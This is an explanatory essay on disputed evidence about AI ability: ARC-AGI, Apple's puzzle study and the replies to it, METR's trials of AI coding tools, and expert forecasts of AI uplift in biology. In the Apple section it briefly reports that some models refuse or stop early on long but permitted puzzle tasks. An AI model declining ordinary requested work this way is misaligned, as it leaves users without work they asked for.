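OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the point when AGI was created. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and pointed out that the games are small and predictable, have fixed goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. It is already thinking about the next test.

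This is the third time the foundation has responded to progress by preparing a harder test, so critics could accuse it of moving the target. In 2019, Chollet discussed an older form of this complaint, the writer Pamela McCorduck's observation that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet replied that the critics had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program lay in the researchers who built it. He argued that skill at a single task couldn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task was to learn new skills.

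ARC was supposed to be a task of that kind, so this reply doesn't justify replacing it. The foundation defends the new versions by saying that each tests a gap the previous one missed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, gives the same account. For instance, the first two versions show the solver all the relevant examples, while the third requires the solver to find the information.

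The dates mostly support the foundation. It had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, well before o3 passed the first version. In 2019, Chollet already considered the format too limited. He suggested an interactive version that would score test-takers by how much feedback they needed, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It has also kept the old scores. Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and the foundation called Astra a step change, so neither was moving the target by denying every success.

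The complaint is stronger when applied to what passing the test was supposed to mean. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. By 2024, he was calling the test a research tool and saying that passing it did not amount to AGI. He had hedged the 2019 claim heavily, and he says he had made the later point dozens of times in the year before the o3 result. Still, a pass meant less by the time it came than a reader of the 2019 paper would have expected.

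No result on a single version of ARC-AGI can refute Chollet's broader view that AI is not yet general. In 2024, however, he named a result that would, writing that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Nobody can observe that directly, because a failure to find such tasks might only mean that the designers hadn't searched for long enough. But the foundation's record provides a rough measure of how hard the search is getting. It took five years for a commercial model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation needed an in-house game studio to build ARC-AGI-3, and a model reached 62.7% in less than six months, or 99.9% with its developer's memory software.

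The next version of ARC-AGI may test Chollet's criterion better than any score. The foundation says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable. Members of the public cannot do either in a 20-minute session. If the foundation stops requiring that its tasks be easy for ordinary people, a believer in AGI could reasonably ask whether it did so because it could no longer find easy tasks that AI systems fail.

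## Apple's puzzle experiments and the argument that followed

Chollet published his puzzles years before a language model did well on them, so people who thought the test unfair had time to object. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a puzzle experiment and its conclusion together. They reported no predictions from anyone who expected the models to succeed. Critics found faults in the design within days, and the two sides argued about how much of the result those faults explained.

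*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models of the same type as o3. The Apple researchers distrusted the mathematics contest scores that developers usually use to advertise these models. On AIME, an American school contest, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but models did worse, possibly because the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. The researchers wanted tasks they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules, so they chose four puzzles whose size is set by a number, N.

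| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping, never backwards | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
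| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of N blocks in total as one stack, moving only the top blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The number of moves grows fastest in Tower of Hanoi. To free the largest disk, the solver has to move the whole tower above it to the spare peg, and later move that tower back on top of the largest disk. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

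Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that don't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer and no tools, and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Each model had to list every move. A program replayed the list and failed it if any move broke the rules. The solution didn't have to be the shortest.

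On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Above a certain size, both kinds scored zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Two further results looked worse for the models. As a puzzle approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less reasoning, even though most were far below their token limit. And when the researchers put an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues had expected carrying out a known method to be much easier than finding one. They suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

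### A reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the idea and ran the experiments, and Claude Opus did most of the writing. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) presented it as a detailed rebuttal. The Decoder reported that Lawsen then explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. According to a passage quoted in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025), a researcher told Lawsen that reviewers regularly receive conference submissions of about that quality. That November, Shin (2025) wrote up a journal club discussion that had treated the reply as genuine work by Anthropic researchers, and added a correction six days later.

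The worst error in the first version was the assumption that a model writes out the complete list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust its tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. The text also gave five tokens per move, while the formulas used ten. Even in the corrected version, the reference to the Apple paper has the catalogue number of the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

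In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the reply as an "error-ridden joke". That was fair to the reply as a whole, but several of its objections can be checked regardless of what Lawsen intended.

### Did the models run out of room?

At ten tokens per move, the figure in Lawsen's corrected version, one complete list of moves for Tower of Hanoi takes this much space:

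| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. If it writes the list once while reasoning, as Apple's prompt requested, and again as its answer, it can manage only 11 disks. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all towers of more than 12 disks from the paper.

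Lack of space can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 4% of the token budget. The errors also came too early to be caused by a lack of space. With ten disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 100 of 1,023. A model that had only run out of tokens would have made correct moves until it stopped.

Lawsen acknowledged the gap and argued that models choose to stop well before the limit. He cited a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The blogger Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, found in his own tests that models decide early on that hundreds of steps are too many and refuse to start. Such refusals would explain why models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, but they do less to explain the illegal moves. The Apple researchers analysed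 only answers in the requested format, so their results don't show how often models refused.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether answer length explained the failures by asking for only a few moves at a time. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each size. Each new prompt started from the position the previous answer had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model worked through the puzzle in a dialogue, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

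Long answers were therefore not the whole problem. The comparison is not exact, because Apple hadn't tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate Apple's scores for other models from its graphs. A fresh prompt also removes the model's record of where it was in the pattern, which may create a new difficulty.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. If the boat holds three people, at most five pairs can cross. Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and the same boat, and counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen wrote that the models scored zero for correctly recognising impossible problems, but he gave no example of a model recognising one.

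Shojaee and colleagues cut the experiment to five pairs or fewer. They explained that the puzzle changes considerably at six pairs, where the best boat size becomes four, but did not say that the removed puzzles were impossible. They also argued that their main finding still held because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

The River Crossing results are a good defence of the finding for the models Shojaee and colleagues tested. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, so a solution fits easily within the token budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong at about the fourth move, although it could list the 31 moves for a five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few River Crossing puzzles of this size or larger for a model to learn from.

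But not all reasoning models had this weakness. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across in total. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution takes almost no planning. Two pairs can cross, one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Every actor stays beside their own agent throughout. The result does show that the model could keep up a simple routine for nearly 200 moves, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

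Blocks World had a smaller fault of this kind. The prompt Lawsen quoted required the shortest sequence of moves, but Apple's program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest sequence can be far harder than finding one that works. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer requires the shortest sequence.

### Writing a program that lists the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but admitted he had run too few trials for reliable statistics.

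Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made a serious version of this argument in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. In the passages The Decoder quotes, he conceded that a language model might lack generalised reasoning in Apple's sense, but thought one with a simple code interpreter "definitely" had it. He asked why anyone should judge the model without such tools when ordinary chatbots already have them.

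Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model can reproduce one without understanding it. This is a reasonable objection to Lawsen's test, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. They compared the critics to a student who complains about having to do integration by hand when software gives the answer instantly. They also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Results on circuit problems suggest that such a model can at least write code that carries out the steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on its strictest count, frontier models got 44 out of 50 problems right (88%) when they could run code, compared with 1% when they couldn't.

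The critics' point also changes the meaning of Apple's finding that models failed at the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the algorithm. A model that can write the Tower of Hanoi program already knows the algorithm, so it learns nothing from seeing it in the prompt. If its difficulty is in carrying out the steps, it should fail at the same size with or without the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that they had found the same thing in Checker Jumping, which models are less likely to have memorised. But the method they supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search that tries possible moves and goes back after a dead end. A model that follows it correctly still has to find the solution, and may have to work through many dead ends. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better control. Its prompts give the optimal strategy for both puzzles and ask for the new position after every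 move, so the researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the board.

### Could small errors cause a collapse?

Listing moves resembles exact-match arithmetic, where small, independent errors make scores drop sharply as answers get longer.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors don't fit the data well. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets. Once the total passes a threshold, the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two constants: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of different ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, it reduces to:

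accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. In the table, c is the number of moves and r is 0.000025, an illustrative value.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors, 0.5% per move | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 46% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 4% |

The last column looks much like the collapse Apple described, with almost perfect scores up to six disks and very few successes by ten, even though the model's method stays the same throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the data very well, but some results deviated from it systematically, and in one case it failed completely. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes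 Gemini.

Shojaee and colleagues believed they had ruled out one version of this explanation. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long answer offers many chances for an unlucky pick. With this randomness on, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine disks. When they turned it off, the model collapsed at eight, so unlucky picks probably didn't cause the collapse. The result doesn't rule out errors in the calculations that rank the tokens, which is where Raju and Netrapalli think the errors arise.

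Accumulating errors can't explain everything either. They don't account for the failures on 11-move river crossings, the shorter reasoning on large puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

### Newer models still have a breaking point

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine puzzles to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Three came from Apple's experiments, and the others included Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on easy versions, but beyond some level of difficulty their accuracy fell abruptly, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Nobody seems to have published comparable results for the stronger models released since.

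Utsho and colleagues did say how they would interpret the outcome. They expected a model that really reasons to decline gradually and one that relies on pattern matching to collapse. But they also pointed out that on Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move produces a sharp collapse, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. A collapse on that puzzle is therefore likely whether the model reasons or matches patterns. Measuring how far the breaking point moves from one generation of models to the next would be more informative.

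### An experiment both sides could have accepted

If Apple had shown Chan a draft of the design in early 2025, he might have noticed the impossible river crossings, and the two sides could have agreed on a version like this.

A neutral judge writes a program that generates the puzzles and solves each one before any model is tested on it. A ten-disk tower has only 3^10 = 59,049 positions, so a computer can search them all. The judge picks the starting and final positions at random, so a model can't just recite the standard solution. The shortest solution never takes more than 1,023 moves. For River Crossing, the judge uses at most five pairs with a three-person boat.

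The model is told in the prompt that it has 64,000 tokens, that a complete list will take about 10,000, and that an incomplete list counts as a failure. The judge records refusals separately from illegal moves. Each condition gets 100 attempts. If a model fails all ten attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 25 straight failures, that upper end is 11%, and after 100 it is 3%.

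The models then attempt the ten-disk puzzles under four conditions, and each side writes down a forecast for every condition. In the last condition, the judge adds an unfamiliar rule, for example that the third-smallest disk may never rest on the middle peg, and discards any puzzle the rule makes impossible. The percentages here are invented.

| Condition | Sceptic expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
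| Full list, no code | 5% | 60% |
| Ten moves at a time, no code | 10% | 85% |
| Code allowed, usual rules | 90% | 95% |
| Code allowed, one unfamiliar rule | 25% | 85% |

Both sides forecast success under the usual rules, so Lawsen's test of programs could hardly have changed anyone's mind. That condition is still useful for checking that the software works. The unfamiliar rule tests Apple's suspicion that models are only reproducing programs they have seen. The stepwise results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that the sceptic's forecast in the second row would have been more accurate, at least for the models of 2025.

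They would also have to agree on what a mixed result means. Suppose the models solve the puzzles with the unfamiliar rule only when they can write programs. Chan would presumably count that as reasoning. The Apple researchers might answer that only work without tools counts, in which case the two sides would agree about what the models can do and disagree about the meaning of "reasoning". That position would need a more careful defence if human volunteers also tried the puzzles, without pen and paper. Shojaee and colleagues reported no human scores on their puzzles. A sceptic who insists on unaided work should say beforehand whether a person who loses track after 100 moves has also failed to reason.

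## METR's trial of AI tools with experienced programmers

Lawrence Chan of METR wanted critics to judge a language model together with its tools. In July 2025, METR published a trial that tested models together with their users, who were experienced programmers. Like similar trials in biology, it measured uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI help than without it.

By then, plenty of evidence seemed to show that AI sped up programming. Models did well on coding benchmarks, and many users said they were working much faster. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a controlled trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, were 56% faster.

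*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's paper on its trial, lists several good reasons to doubt that this applied to ordinary work. Writing a basic web server is unlike most professional programming, and the task probably resembles a lot of the models' training data. Other researchers had studied real work, but they counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before they become part of the program). AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by leading people to split one change into two.

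A randomized trial could address complaints from both sides. Sceptics can't call the tasks artificial if developers work on ones they already wanted to do, and defenders can't say the researchers chose a bad AI tool if developers can use any tool they like. Because the researchers time a task that was fixed in advance, extra lines of code don't count as progress. METR had no obvious stake in finding that the tools helped little. It described AI systems as impressive and advancing quickly (METR, 2025), and wanted to know when they might start to speed up AI research itself.

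### A coin flip for each task

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One was scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Another was jsdom, which Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, describes as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid $150 an hour, and each task went through the same steps:

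1. The developer described a real task, ideally one that would take two hours or less, and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. METR flipped a simulated coin.
3. Depending on the result, the developer could use any AI tools (or none), or had to work without generative AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review. They then reported the time they had spent, including time on corrections the reviewer asked for.

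The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR randomized tasks rather than developers because 16 people are too few to divide into two groups. With eight in each, a couple of unusually fast developers could decide the result. When every developer works under both conditions, their speed affects both averages. Random assignment also prevents developers from saving AI for the tasks that suit it, which would make AI look better than it is. Tasks still differ in difficulty, but with many tasks assigned at random, neither condition should get much harder ones.

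With 246 tasks, some imbalance remained. The developers had forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 for tasks where the developer was allowed to use AI tools and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is e^β − 1. AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages and 19% longer in the regression estimate.

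The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, not requiring them to. In recordings of AI-allowed tasks, they worked without it about 16% of the time. Because AI use was optional, a developer who knew exactly when it would help should never have been slower with permission to use it than without.

### What people forecast and what METR measured

METR also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers and offered them money for accuracy. The table shows how long a task would take with AI allowed if it takes 100 minutes without AI.

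| Forecast or result | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes. Just after doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

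The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. They could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they generally overestimated how much it helped. This may explain why they kept using it when it slowed them down. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

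In the screen recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and solving it by hand.

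The trial gives much stronger evidence against the forecasts than for a slowdown. On the logarithmic scale of the regression, the interval implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.08. A true effect of zero would be about 2 standard errors from the measured result, the 24% saving the developers expected would be nearly 6 away, and the experts' forecasts would be more than 8 away. Chance could therefore conceivably have produced the measured slowdown if the tools had no effect, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a large saving on these tasks.

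When deciding how to present the result, METR considered emphasising only the gap between expectations and reality, rather than whether AI had made the developers faster or slower. The paper reports both, and the slowdown got much of the attention. *Study on AI Coding Tools* (Tsai, 2025) quotes METR, which called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting", and the journalist Thomas Claburn, who wrote that the tools had led developers to hallucinate much as the models do.

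### Were these the wrong developers, projects or models?

Many defenders of AI tools said the developers hadn't learned to use them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, for example, theorized that developers have to learn the tools before they get a significant boost. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the study, although 93% had used language models in some form. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had already used Cursor. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks also made little difference.

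The best evidence for the objection was a single developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, whom AI seemed to speed up by about 25%. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. When both are counted, the speedup for highly experienced users falls to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether hundreds of hours of practice would help. But the objection doesn't excuse the experts' forecasts, because METR had told them how many of the developers had used such tools before.

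METR largely agreed with a second complaint, that the projects were unusual. People who have worked on a program for five years don't need much help understanding it, and they know things about it that nobody has written down. One developer said the model lacked the context to keep a particular line, which was needed for a "weird case of backwards compatibility". The slowdown was also larger on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might still speed up new projects or work on unfamiliar code, and that they had no evidence about most programmers. Second Thoughts (2025) drew a suitably narrow conclusion, that there was "at least one cohort that AI tools still aren't serving".

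These projects' standards also help explain why the trial's results differ from those of the benchmarks. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, METR found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such a solution could pass a benchmark that only runs the code, but a reviewer on one of these projects would send it back.

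The trial had only sixteen developers, but the precision of its result depends more on the 246 tasks. When METR recalculated the confidence interval, grouping the tasks by developer made little difference, while repeatedly resampling both developers and tasks made the interval somewhat wider. The small sample is a bigger problem for explaining the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including over-optimism and unreliable output, but warned that they had too little data to be confident about any one cause.

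METR also checked whether the developers had misreported their time. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports.

The models were close to the best available in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the work. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold for later models. They said developers might soon see a significant speedup even on these projects, but only repeating the trial could show whether that happened.

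### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February, when it had data on more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can do much of a task on their own.

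| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but said the new data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were nevertheless citing the study as proof of an 18% boost.

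The study ran into trouble because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some turned it down because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, in case he was assigned to do it without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept this condition.

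Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, saving 23% overall. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of about 16%. If he holds back all four, it will measure 5%. Assigning tasks by coin flip still gives a fair comparison on the tasks he submits, but those tasks no longer represent his work as a whole. The measured saving also falls if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

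Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip, which makes even that comparison less reliable. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. If developers mostly abandon the longest of these tasks, working without AI will look quicker than it is.

Both kinds of selection make AI look less useful, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. Selection is also a poor explanation for the change since the first trial, because it should have pushed the results the other way. But the bound isn't certain, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while waiting for one, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other.

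Becker and colleagues had noted in the original paper that heavy AI users might stay away, and one developer told them afterwards that he probably wouldn't take part again for this reason. In early 2025 this seemed to be a minor concern. A year later, METR should have expected to measure a small time saving if AI helped only a little, and also if it helped so much that people kept their best examples out of the trial. The likelihood ratio between those two views was therefore close to 1, which made the result weak evidence for either over the other.

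*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst's paper, raises the estimated overall speedup from 6% to about 20% by adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup, and said the 20% figure was not a best guess.

METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter trials at higher pay, so that more people would tolerate the no-AI condition. It could give everyone the same set tasks, as in the Copilot trial, but this would revive the complaint that the work is artificial. Or it could assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who depend on AI would be even less likely to join, and METR would need many more participants.

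Surveying people is also much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and they reported a median speedup of 3 times. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

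METR is cautious about these figures because the developers in its first trial had been wrong about their own speed by about 40 percentage points. It examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could see public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they had lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier results. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less.

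### Counting output instead of time

Researchers can avoid the problem of refusals by observing people who have chosen to use AI. They then have to work out what those people would have produced without it and decide what counts as output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured pull requests per developer at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

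Some of that increase may not have been due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using the tools and kept rising as they used them more.

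This estimate is less secure than one based on random assignment, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. A productive month could lead to heavy AI use as well as result from it. When He and colleagues used two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the average effects were 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

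A company that sets a target for pull requests should expect more of them, whether or not more work gets done. He and colleagues found no sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over. Developers had to undo changes at about the same rate as before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss slower damage to the code.

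The results also support METR's caution about its choice of projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the company's code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, where the effect was not statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further towards the software's users. Demirer had also worked on the Copilot trial. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents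 that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that remains at each stage. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide whether it is ready to release. AI-written code is a poor substitute for that work, so even an unlimited supply of it would increase releases by only a limited amount. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

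These figures are compatible with METR's, because a developer can take longer over each task and still finish more of them by running several agents at once, and because the tools had improved a great deal since early 2025. Someone who thinks AI is transforming programming can cite the 180% rise in commits, while a sceptic can cite the 30% rise in releases among the same developers. To bet on next year's tools, they would first have to agree which measure in the table would decide the bet.

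## Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon is also a question about uplift, but researchers can't test this directly and have to rely on proxies. In 2025 they tried two, a written exam for the models and a laboratory trial with beginners, and the results gave very different impressions.

Sceptics think chatbots mostly repeat what an amateur could find online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concludes from the evidence then available that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack, compared with internet access alone. An attacker also has to make something physical, and much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice. Other people worry that a model can now replace an experienced colleague. Seth Donoughe of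 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, is quoted in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. He thinks lack of access to the right expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed.

### Experts name the evidence that would worry them

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a measured record of high accuracy). They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Then they estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some particular ability. These are some of the median expert's answers:

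| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting exam | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

Like Christiano before the Olympiad, the experts said in advance how much a particular result would change their forecasts. Those forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. A forecaster who gave 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if the model matched the virologists in time, could consistently give the model at most a 20% chance of doing so, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most of the experts passed this check easily, since they didn't expect the model to match the virologists until after 2030.

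The order of the second and third estimates is odd, because a good exam score is only a proxy for practical ability and should worry people less than proof that half of all amateurs could make a virus. The two medians come from separate questions and the gap between them is small, so it may mean nothing. The experts may also have thought that a model this good would help trained scientists. Either way, they don't seem to have given the exam much less weight for being indirect.

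The exam was the Virology Capabilities Test, which Donoughe and colleagues wrote with help from virologists. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The questions cover knowledge that is hard to look up, including how to interpret images and what experienced scientists tell their juniors in person. According to Chow, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 43.8%. METR (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

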